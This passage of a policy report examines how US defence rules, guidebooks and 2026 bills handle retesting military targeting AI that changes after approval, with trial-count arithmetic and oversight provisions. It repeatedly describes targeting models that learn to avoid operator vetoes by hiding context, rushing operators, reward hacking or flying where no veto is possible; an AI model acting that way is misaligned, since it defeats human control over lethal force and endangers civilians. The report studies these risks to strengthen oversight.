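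In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a Civil War photo website for two weeks after it added the newer model. Users knew that the model was new, but not how it differed, and could switch between the versions. Seven preferred the new one. Users also invented contradictory explanations of how the models worked. One suspected that the new model read text in the photographs, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time. The study didn't measure whether knowing about the change made users more accurate, but it suggests that people who are told only that a model has changed will guess at how it differs.

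Some indirect evidence suggests that trained people would use a more informative notice. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the label described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. The comparable public sample barely distinguished between the two. So a label such as "retrained last night, not yet fully tested" might make a military operator more careful. To show the operator where to be careful, a notice would need to name the new errors, for example "more likely to mistake ambulances for military lorries at dusk", and engineers would first have to find them.

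Hatherley concludes that similar remedies each have significant limits or risks. The remedies include explanations that compare the old and new versions, regular reports on how a model has changed, and compatible updates. Experts surveyed for *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) wanted automated teammates to report changes in their state and warn people when failure was likely. This shows demand for such notices, but not that they work.

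Retraining operators is better justified than relying on notices alone, because people can practise with the new version and see where it fails. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases and building trust through experience, though he warns that simulators struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which intervention matters most. Before a release went live, a crew could work through recorded proposals with known answers. The Marvin players had 75 cases after the update, and the same number would take a crew an hour and a quarter at one minute each. That is practical for a monthly release but hard to fit in before every sortie, and the crew would need a new set of tested cases each time a drone adjusted itself.

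Bansal and colleagues and Mohanty and colleagues tested what happens when a model changes, but they studied online workers and photography enthusiasts. Research with military personnel has mostly addressed other questions. The West Point study tested how cadets responded to advice, not to an update. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed more than 200 hours of Canadian test flights to see how trust rises and falls, but concentrated on normal operations. In a direct test, researchers would let experienced crews use a target aid long enough to learn its faults, then update it and compare crews who got no notice, a detailed notice or a practice session. The researchers would need to measure how many wrong targets each group approved, since a crew can feel confident in a new version without being any better at judging it.

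## Test and evaluation provisions for weapons that learn

The Pentagon's manual for testing AI in weapons under realistic conditions, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the systems most likely to learn to avoid vetoes. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it covers an image classifier that trains on vetoes as correction labels. It does not yet cover a target aid that treats each veto as a lost reward, or a language model that briefs the operator. The operational test office, which issued the manual, plans to extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI when test procedures for them mature.

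These systems still have to be tested despite the exclusion, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't exempt them. But their testers have to work without the manual's detailed procedures. In July 2026, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list of Pentagon policies, still showed the manual with its original date and no recorded changes.

### What current guidance says about learning after fielding

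This guidance is recent. A 2023 National Academies report examined whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, and described the Air Force as still in the early stages of adopting modern AI. The manual followed in December 2024.

The Department of Defense manual requires test plans for the systems it covers to state when, how and how often developers train each model, including whether they train it during a test. The plans must also identify which tests to repeat as training continues. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding, and must have a strategy to stop data from the field harming the model's behaviour. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour as the system learns. However, the manual sets no minimum number of trials and no limit on how far a model may change. It also doesn't require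 testers to finish testing before the weapon's next mission.

Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building and improving a system. One, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, came out on 27 February 2025, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. It advises that when a system keeps learning, regression tests should cover its worst-case performance as well as its average. A small change in an image can sharply change a neural network's answer, so good results on two similar images don't guarantee a good result on one in between. The guidebook therefore recommends adversarial searches, in which testers use each result to decide where to look for the next failure. It leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to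 a later edition.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers learning in use, which it calls "dynamic learning" and describes as not yet widespread. It warns that test results for such a system are only a snapshot. In its example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but testers would need to find out how the vehicle now handles other brown terrain. The guidebook also warns that a system may forget how to handle rare but important situations if its everyday missions don't include them.

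The same guidebook lists risks from too much caution. An enemy might exploit a weapon that could have learned but didn't, and burdensome testing could delay a useful capability. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it may not cover software that only ranks targets for a person.

Neither guidebook is binding, and programmes don't always follow Pentagon guidance on AI, as NPR reported in October. Independent oversight is also limited. In February 2026 the operational test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes using one fast procurement route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

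### How many trials a new version needs

Suppose a failure means proposing a civilian vehicle as a target. A version with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without one. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 300 trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for a claim that it is below 0.1%. If one trial fails, the number needed to support the 1% claim rises from 299 to 473. Even a version with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A sensible test plan would therefore include extra trials and specify beforehand how many failures are acceptable.

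If developers update the model every week and no earlier evidence carries over, the testers have to start again each time. The table uses assumed times of ten seconds for a simulated trial and 20 minutes for a live one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials per update | Trials per year | Simulation time per year | Live test time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 300 | 15,600 | 43 hours | 5,200 hours |
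| 0.1% or more | 3,000 | 156,000 | 433 hours | 52,000 hours |

Meeting the last figure would keep six test ranges busy day and night. Simulation is much cheaper, but testers first have to show that it represents the real weapon well enough. Learning in use could require far more testing than weekly updates. If 500 drones each learned separately, a single round of learning would require 150,000 trials to support even the 1% claim for every drone.

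Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If all 52 versions in a year were that bad, the chance of at least one passing would be 93%. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% would take about 690 trials without a failure for each version.

These calculations require independent trials. Three hundred frames from ten videos may amount to only ten trials if all the frames in a video succeed or fail together. Ten trials without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

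The trials also have to include enough of the situations that matter. If ambulances make up 1% of ordinary traffic, 300 trials might include three of them. A model that makes no errors on those three could still wrongly propose 63% of ambulances as targets. To support a claim that the error rate for ambulances is at most 1%, testers would need about 300 trials with ambulances.

### When earlier evidence carries over

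Testers can sometimes reuse earlier results after a weapon learns. In the bounded design described earlier, a drone proposes vehicles that score above 0.8, and learning can shift a score by at most 0.05. Learning can therefore change the result only for images that the approved model scored between 0.75 and 0.85. If 60 images in a library of 3,000 fall in that range, testers can rerun those 60 and keep the other 2,940 results.

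For larger changes, testers can run the old and new versions on the same recordings. The Department of Defense manual lists this comparison, called differential testing, among its methods. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree, so its failure rate can't exceed the old version's failure rate plus the rate of disagreement.

For example, 736 trials of the old version without a failure support a failure rate below 0.5% with 97.5% confidence. If the two versions then agree on 736 fresh recordings, that supports a rate of disagreement below 0.5% with the same confidence. Together, these results support a failure rate below 1% for the new version with 95% confidence. Testers do not have to identify the vehicles in the second set, so a computer can make the comparison overnight. But an update that corrects a fault should disagree with the old version somewhere,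 and people would then have to examine the disagreements and decide which version was right.

Testers might also give earlier results partial weight. If each update reduced the value of earlier trials by 10%, 30 new clean trials a week would eventually maintain the equivalent of 300. With a 50% reduction, maintaining that level would take 150 a week. But testers must judge how large the reduction should be, and an average figure can be badly wrong for one type of target. If an update changes how the model recognises ambulances, the old ambulance results may no longer apply, even if the results for tanks still hold. Earlier evidence also loses value when the drone moves to new terrain or the enemy changes tactics.

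### Existing requirements and possible additions

The table separates binding Pentagon rules, published proposals, and additions inferred from the calculations and experiments above. The manual's requirements apply only to the types of AI it covers.

| Provision | Already required | Published proposal or advice | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare what may change | Test plans state when, how and how often models train | – | List vetoes and stored memory by name |
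| Freeze and verify the version | Test plans track model and data versions | – | Lock the software during missions and check it before launch |
| Approve a range of changes | – | Guidebook advice to set acceptable ranges of behaviour; medical-device rules | Approve specific kinds of targeting update in advance |
| Limit total change | Senior review compares some weapons with the approved version | Assaad and McFarland: review what a weapon might learn before its next review | Set separate limits for ambulances and other protected objects |
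| Control the use of vetoes | – | Guidebook advice to look for reward hacking | Reward correct proposals, whatever the operator decided |
| Audit independently | Testers withhold some test data from developers | Guidebook advice to monitor fielded systems | Audit real proposals without showing the operator's decision |
| Seed wrong targets | Testers assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour | – | Compare how many wrong targets operators catch with each version |
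| Enforce limits outside the model | Weapons stop or ask for input when they can't stay within intended limits | Guidebook advice on runtime assurance | Prevent learning from altering those limits |
| Roll back | Test organisations support monitoring, for example through the ability to revert | – | Restore stored memory along with the model |

### Declaring what may change, and freezing the rest

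A declaration would list every part of the weapon that may change after approval, the data that may change each part, and who must approve the changes. For a target aid, it would state whether the model trains on refusals and whether notes from one mission carry over to the next. An auditor could then notice if the screen layout had begun to vary even though the developer had declared it fixed.

Requiring a declaration from the developer is probably the easiest provision to adopt. The Department of Defense manual already requires model cards and data cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and limitations and the sources of its data. But a declaration shows only what the developer intends, so someone still has to check that the software complies. Even if it does, the model can learn something harmful from data it was allowed to use.

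Freezing the software during missions would prevent the system from changing while operators are using it. Before launch, the drone would calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its software, and compare it with the approved version's. Changing even one parameter would produce a different hash. The check should cover settings and stored memory as well as parameters.

A matching fingerprint shows that the drone has the approved version, but not that the version is safe where the drone is operating. The main drawback is that the drone can't adapt during a mission. It could still record useful examples for engineers to use in the next update.

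### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical-device law offers a model for approving updates before the manufacturer develops them. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying for approval each time.

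A plan for a drone might allow developers to retrain it to recognise tanks in snow, using images whose contents analysts have verified. Each update would have to pass specified tests before release. Adding supply lorries to the target list would fall outside the plan and need a new review. Such a plan would speed up expected corrections and let senior officials concentrate on less predictable changes.

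The Department of Defense directive seems to leave room for this. It requires a new senior review when a modified weapon falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved", so officials could define that scope to include certain updates. They would have to do much of the work before the first approval, and the plan would be only as reliable as its tests. Medicine is also an easier setting, because a hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. A military unit may never learn what it hit, and its enemy is trying to fool the model.

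A plan should also limit total change from the approved version. Counting the test images that now get a different answer is a better measure of this change than comparing parameters. Parameter comparisons are unreliable because a small change in parameters can reverse an important decision, while a large one may have little effect.

A single overall limit could hide a dangerous change. If 30 images in a library of 3,000 show ambulances, a 1% limit would allow the model to change its answer on all of them. Separate limits for ambulances, buses and other protected objects would catch this. They would still miss changes on objects that aren't in the library, and would sometimes delay a useful update until officials had reviewed it.

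### Controlling what vetoes teach

Developers need to examine every part of the reward that depends on whether an attack went ahead. The simplest rule, keeping vetoes out of the reward, isn't enough if a drone is still rewarded for each target it destroys, because it then gets no reward for a vetoed attack.

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a contractor who earns more for a chemical detector that rarely misses an attack. Training may then produce so many false alarms that soldiers can't use the device. The guidebook advises testers to find out what developers are trying to maximise and what incentives their contracts contain. For reinforcement learning systems, it treats detecting reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as a key task. Testers could apply the same advice to a target aid that is rewarded for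 approvals.

A better reward would depend on whether the proposed target was correct, regardless of what the operator decided. Analysts would determine this from the full sensor record and any later evidence. They would check both approvals and refusals before using them as training labels.

This provision would remove the direct incentive to hide context or rush the operator. It wouldn't stop a model from learning the analysts' mistakes. Checking could also be slow. If a fleet makes 5,000 proposals per flight and analysts take two minutes to check each one, they would need 167 hours. Checking a random 5% would take about eight hours, but would leave much less data for training.

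### Blind audits

The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, so that they cannot train a model on it. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly choose a trusted agent to help maintain the data. Frequent updates make this safeguard less effective, because developers learn a little about the hidden data each time they find out whether a version passed. The manual suggests enlarging the dataset over time, and testers could also retire old data.

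A withheld dataset can't show which targets the system proposes in the field. For that, independent reviewers need to audit a random sample of real proposals, including those that operators approved. The reviewers shouldn't know which version made each proposal or what the operator decided. They should see the rest of the record, because if they saw only the operator's screen, they would miss the same details as the operator.

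In the earlier target-aid example, hiding context raised the share of approved proposals that were wrong from 12% to 29%. Reviewers could detect a rise that large by auditing about 90 approved proposals from each version. This and the following comparisons use an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect, especially if the reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers who made no mistakes would need about 1,140 proposals per version to distinguish a 2% rate of wrong proposals from a 4% rate. If they misjudged 10% of proposals, the apparent rates would be 11.6% and 13.2%, and they would need about 6,700 per version. Giving reviewers better evidence about each target may therefore be more useful than enlarging the audit.

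### Seeded wrong targets

Testers can measure operators' vetoes directly by mixing known wrong targets into a realistic exercise, either in a simulator or with the weapons disconnected. They can then compare the share of wrong targets that operators catch with each version. If that share fell from 80% to 70%, operators would be approving 30% of wrong targets instead of 20%, an increase of half.

| Change in catch rate | Seeded wrong targets needed per version |
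|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | about 20 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |

The first row matches the earlier example in which the software hid the context, so testers would probably detect that even in a small exercise. The third row is a more realistic aim for routine testing. Even with 290 cases per version, testers would miss a real fall to 70% one time in five, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two versions are equally safe.

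The exercise should also include correct targets, since an operator who refuses everything would catch every wrong target. With equal numbers of each, testing one version would take 580 decisions. At one minute per decision, 20 operators could each finish their share in about half an hour. They would need fresh cases for each new version so they couldn't rely on memory. Weekly updates would use up about 15,000 seeded wrong targets a year. If a few operators make most of the decisions, testers would need more cases, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

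Both versions should present the same seeded targets, so that any difference comes from the screen, the timing or the explanation. The exercise therefore won't show whether a model has learned to propose the kinds of wrong target that operators usually miss, but blind audits of real proposals can. Developers must also keep the seeded cases out of the training data, or the system may learn to handle the test differently from a real mission.

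### Limits outside the learning component

Engineers can put some limits in separate software that the learning component can't change. Both guidebooks call a version of this runtime assurance. A monitor checks the system as it operates and can switch to a simpler, more dependable controller or put the system into a safe state. For a drone, the monitor could enforce the permitted area, the time limit and the maximum number of attacks. It could also keep each proposal on the operator's screen for a minimum time, so that the model couldn't learn to rush the operator's decisions.

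Such limits can't distinguish a tank from a farm lorry, but a second recognition model might help. Suppose 5% of the first model's proposals are wrong and the second model catches 90% of those errors. Then 0.5% of the original proposals would be errors that get through. But if the second model can never catch half of the errors, because both models learned from the same poor images, and catches 90% of the rest, the figure would be 2.75%.

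The monitor needs its own tests. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems says testers should check that the monitor can detect when the learned model is unreliable, that the system switches to the backup in time, and that the backup can perform the task. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems adds that defining the boundary of safe behaviour is a significant challenge and that monitoring uses computing power.

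The same guidebook describes a 2023 case that shows why these checks matter. Experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after it had completed the required airworthiness and safety processes. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including inadequate protection against leaving the safe flight range and unclear procedures for handing control between the software and a person. The manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person might also have been unsafe. The test team made 49 changes to its flight procedures.

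### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one behaves badly. It can stop a fault from continuing while engineers look for the cause, but it doesn't detect faults. The Department of Defense manual lists the ability to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode as an example of the monitoring that test organisations must support. It doesn't specify how quickly a system should revert.

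Engineers would need to save the old model together with its settings and stored memory. If they restored only the model, it might still use notes that the faulty version had written. Units should also practise restoring the old version, because an operator used to the new one may no longer remember where the old one fails.

An armed force could limit the damage further by installing an update on 25 of its 500 drones first, so that a serious fault would initially affect only 5% of the fleet. But evidence would build up more slowly, and units would have to manage two versions at once. Rollback may also be a poor choice if the enemy has already learned to fool the old version.

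### Retesting when the current version has a known fault

The best objection to these provisions is that testing a correction leaves the known fault in the field longer. How long to test should depend on how much harm the delay does and how likely the correction is to introduce a new fault.

The earlier fleet flew 20 sorties a day and wrongly attacked an ambulance on 1% of them, so each day of delay in releasing the correction adds an expected 0.2 wrongful attacks. If the correction has a 10% chance of introducing a new fault that would cause 0.4 wrongful attacks a day and go unnoticed for 30 days, releasing it untested adds an expected 1.2 wrongful attacks. A test that catches 80% of such faults would prevent 0.96 of these, so testing reduces the expected total if it takes less than about five days.

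Testers could do a lot in five days if they had prepared. Three thousand simulated trials at ten seconds each would take just over eight hours, and a seeded exercise could run the next day if crews had already been through one with the old version. Three hundred live trials at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours, too long for most emergencies unless several ranges worked at once. Live testing of a corrected model might therefore have to continue after a limited release.

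Commanders can reduce the harm while a correction is being tested. They could keep the drones away from hospitals, require a second person to approve each lorry as a target, or switch off the affected function. If this lowers the daily risk, a longer test becomes worthwhile. A correction that only makes a weapon hold its fire more often could go through a shorter test, although holding fire can endanger troops who rely on the system to stop incoming missiles.

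Existing policy tries to combine speed with testing. The directive has a rule on rapid reprogramming, and the Department of Defense manual requires testers to automate as much as possible. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's test policies require more iterative methods, including digital twins, which are computer models kept up to date with the real system. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

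Fast testing works best for updates issued as releases, because testers can check a single version before it spreads through the fleet. When drones learn separately during operations, full retesting after each change would require too many trials. The practical choices are to hold back changes until the next release or to restrict them so tightly that most of the earlier test evidence still applies.

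## What US bills would require, and who would do the testing

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would set rules for weapons that change after approval. None had passed by early December. Two of the most detailed would rely heavily on the operational test office, which Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered cut by about half in 2025.

### The defence authorisation bill in December 2026

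The bills' requirements are most likely to become law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly act that sets defence policy. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason.

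On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards a package that would combine the NDAA with stopgap government funding beyond 11 December. Thune said the NDAA had "come together" well enough to pass, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. A compromise text could appear within days, but the House Armed Services Committee's page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists only the House's own texts, so the latest provisions available for comparison are those the two chambers drafted separately.

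Basumallik and colleagues compared the two committee drafts in July, and either may have changed since. The House draft gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. That policy must preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. As described, the House draft would still let the Pentagon decide for itself what happens when a weapon changes. The Senate draft prescribes a policy in much more detail and sets firmer minimum standards, while repeating the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

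A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The rules include a provision on human authority over lethal force from Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported the provision in June. Kelly also introduced a separate bill, but its wording may differ from what the committee adopted.

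### The HALO Act and Kelly's bill compared

Kelly's separate bill is the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Four days later, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act. Both bills went to the Armed Services Committee. If they don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

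| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | HALO Act | Kelly's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | A designated commander has "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | "Ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the weapon's operational context |
| Intervention | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all functions | Means to intervene or terminate, "when appropriate given system design" |
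| Monitoring | Identify changes that need more testing | Identify changes that need more testing or legal review | Operators can supervise missions, where the design suits it |
| Retesting | "Any further changes" need appropriate testing | Almost the same wording | After any "significant software update" or change in surroundings |
| New senior review | If a modified weapon "substantially" differs | If it "materially" differs | No separate rule |
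| Records | Auditable data sources | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions |
| Incidents | Standards for collecting data after fielding | Repository run by the operational test office | Repository set up by the defence secretary, including near misses |

Much of the testing section in Schiff's HALO Act comes from the directive, including the rule on the state transition matrix. The act would therefore write the directive's gaps into law. Like the directive, it doesn't define "system algorithms", so a developer could still argue that new parameters don't trigger a senior review.

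Under the act, each weapon must have constraints on its actions, targets, area, time and context, which it "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". This limit is the act's most important addition. It is stronger than the UN text of December 2025, which covers only significant changes and requires only "human intervention". An operator who rejects a truck as a target, for example, has intervened without explicitly authorising the drone to attack anything new.

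The act doesn't specify whether a commander could authorise changes in general terms before launch, which would weaken the rule badly. It's also unclear whether the act covers the case of the lorry under a tarpaulin, because a drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank may still be following an order to attack only tanks. But "modify" seems to cover narrowing the range of targets as well as widening it, so a drone that learned to ignore a class of targets might also need permission, even if the change only made it attack fewer targets.

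Another clause would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised person hasn't already selected. This would remove one reason for a weapon to avoid its operator. In the earlier example, a drone learned to fly through a valley with no radio link because nobody could veto its attacks there. Under this rule, it couldn't attack new targets in the valley. The value of that route would fall from 0.8 to −0.1, against 0.45 for the open route, so even an algorithm that counts vetoes as losses would choose the open route, where the operator can veto attacks. The rule has a considerable military drawback, since an enemy could stop attacks on new targets by jamming the link.

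The HALO Act would also narrow the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive exempts them from senior review unless they have a mode intended for autonomous use. The act exempts only those "without capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". The Altius, which can reportedly complete a mission alone, would probably lose its exemption. A targeting system that actually needs a person's approval for every strike would keep it, even if its model had trained on many refusals.

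Kelly's bill is shorter and relies more on certification. Before the Pentagon fields a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision, the operational test office must certify that the weapon has passed its tests, "including retesting following any significant software update". The bill doesn't specify whether an update after fielding suspends the certification, or who decides whether an update is significant. It also has no rule for adding up small changes, and officials could call each of the ten small updates in the earlier example insignificant.

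Kelly's bill goes further than the directive's periodic review of operator training. It would require "continuous retraining tied to software updates and system changes" and regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand. The HALO Act would require quarterly reviews of training. That would suit weapons with infrequent updates, but a weapon updated weekly could change a dozen times between reviews.

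A third bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), comes from Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. It would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions mostly for defence against incoming attacks. It also covers software that recommends targets for lethal operations, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Before such software is used in operations, a senior official would have to check that it has logs, continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it, and then approve it. This would close much of the gap for planning tools that Directive 3000.09 may not cover. It is less clear whether a retrained version would need its own approval.

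### What the bills would do about vetoes

The HALO Act and Kelly's bill have no rule on training a system with its operators' refusals. Gillibrand's provisions on approval, accountability and incident reports don't mention such training. Basumallik and colleagues don't mention it either in their comparison of the House and Senate drafts.

Under the HALO Act, tests "may", but don't have to, examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a system's recommendations. If testers repeated this for each new version, they could find out whether training had changed the system in a way that leaves operators less time. A test of timing could still miss a detail that the software had left off the screen.

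Kelly's incident repository would record cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody carried out the attack, so a justified veto would often count. Investigators would get evidence that may now stay within a single unit, but they could draw the wrong conclusion from the number of reports. In the earlier worked example, hiding context halved vetoes and tripled wrong approvals. If operators reported only their vetoes, the repository would show half as many incidents for the version that hid context, even though it was more dangerous.

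Gillibrand's bill would require companies that provide frontier models to report newly discovered "deceptive behavior" or evasion of safeguards within seven days. This requirement might cover a language model that learned to leave awkward facts out of an operator's briefing, but a small image classifier is unlikely to count as a frontier model.

All three bills require records or logs, and the two weapons bills specifically require records of operators' actions. Investigators need these records, but a developer would need the same records to train a model on vetoes, and neither weapons bill restricts that use. The simplest amendment would require developers to declare whether a model trains on operators' decisions and how a refusal affects its reward.

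### Waivers and notices to Congress

Under the present directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Any of the senior officials responsible for the review can ask for a waiver. A waiver makes sense if, for example, an enemy's new drones are killing troops and a weapon that could stop them would otherwise have to wait for two rounds of approval.

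Basumallik and colleagues explain that Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver in writing within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex. Until the end of 2029, an earlier act also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers.

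The notice lets Congress ask questions, but doesn't let it stop the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send an update if a waiver outlasts its estimated duration, and they suggest requiring one. The notice can also go out of date when the weapon changes. If engineers retrain a model every week, the committees might receive a description of a version that has already been replaced four times. Requiring an updated notice whenever the targeting model changes materially would address this.

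The Senate draft of the NDAA doesn't address the existing waiver, according to Basumallik and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The HALO Act has exceptions for some fast defensive systems but no general waiver for urgent need. Within about a year of its enactment, the defence secretary would have to stop using any covered weapon he couldn't attest was compliant. The same clause also calls for any justification for "continued use" of that weapon while it is being fixed, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop. Kelly's bill has no waiver either, though it requires its design features only "to the maximum extent practicable".

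### Whether to put the directive into law

Supporters of a law point out that the Pentagon can easily change its own policy, since it can revise the directive first and brief Congress afterwards. If the retesting rules were in a statute, officials who wanted to weaken them would need a vote in both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the fiscal 2027 NDAA for a similar reason, to make sure the Pentagon upholds safety, ethics and its legal obligations.

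Opponents can reply that a law that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct. Senator Rounds worries that an AI policy may be out of date within six months, and a statute is harder to update than a policy. The HALO Act, for example, ties weapons to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". That would prevent a later secretary from quietly removing a principle, but it would also keep programmes tied to the old wording if the Pentagon improved it. The state transition matrix is a worse candidate for legislation, because retraining can make a neural network dangerous without changing the matrix.

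The HALO Act may also leave more discretion than its supporters expect. It requires "rigorous" checks of every covered weapon's hardware and software, but only "appropriate" testing of changes made after the first operational tests. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) see important gaps in how the Senate's proposals would protect civilians.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the rigidity. Congress could put all or part of the directive into law while still letting the Pentagon depart from it when necessary. If Congress chose stricter rules, it could make them expire after one or two years, so that lawmakers would have to review them. But a divided Congress might then let useful protections lapse.

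The disagreement is narrower if the law covers duties and leaves methods to policy. The duties to test a changed targeting model before its next use, keep the operator's record, and tell Congress about a waiver don't depend on how the model works. But the number of trials and the images used in them will change with the technology. Kelly's bill partly follows this division by giving the operational test office 18 months to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons.

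### The operational test office after the 2025 cuts

Congress created the office in 1983 to give the defence secretary assessments of weapons that didn't come from the people buying them. The services' own test organisations run most of the trials, while the office approves the test plans, checks the results and reports on them.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office was duplicating work and slowing the delivery of weapons. The services kept their own testers, so operational testing continued, but fewer people outside the services could examine it.

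Money alone doesn't explain the choice, because the expected saving from the test office is about 0.03% of the department's recommended funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the department and lists drones among the areas that should get more than the president requested.

The bills would add to the office's work. Kelly's bill would require it to write the public standards and certify every unsupervised autonomous weapon. Certification would include an independent attempt to fool or jam each weapon. The HALO Act would require the office to approve test plans, direct testing after changes, set standards for monitoring and run the incident repository. Neither bill sets a minimum number of staff.

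Frequent updates could quickly use up that capacity. Suppose the office had to review weekly updates to ten weapons, and each review took one specialist a week. That would be 520 reviews a year, enough to occupy about 11 people, or a quarter of the reduced staff. The HALO Act would require testing regardless of a weapon's procurement route, including one fast route on which the office oversees few programmes. But without more staff to check the results, the office would have to approve updates on little evidence or delay useful ones.

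### Autonomous Warfare Command and the power to test

While Congress considers giving the test office more to do, the Pentagon is creating a command to buy and use autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth announced it on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army or Navy has over its own people and equipment. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and link operators with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation.

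A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets dates of 31 December for consulting Congress on the command's powers and 7 January for nominating a four-star commander. The command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. It needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that if no legislation passes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

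Whether the command would also test its weapons isn't publicly settled. The plans Vincent describes cover procurement, careers and command, but don't assign authority over testing. The services have their own test organisations, so a command with "service-like" powers could have one too. Even then, the operational test office would keep its statutory duties unless Congress changed them.

Supporters of a single command have a strong argument that it could correct failures faster. Its operators would be the first to notice that tanks covered in tyres had fooled a model. They could collect the images, work with engineers on a correction and test it under the conditions in which they fight. An outside office might need weeks to understand the problem. Troops also have good reason to want honest tests, since a weapon that fails can get them killed.

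That incentive is weaker for some of the faults that matter most here. A drone that misses tanks endangers the unit using it, but one that attacks farm lorries mainly endangers other people. A command that the Pentagon judges by how quickly it fields weapons might also treat a falling veto rate as proof of progress. A second review can find faults that the first one missed, as happened with the uncrewed aircraft in 2023.

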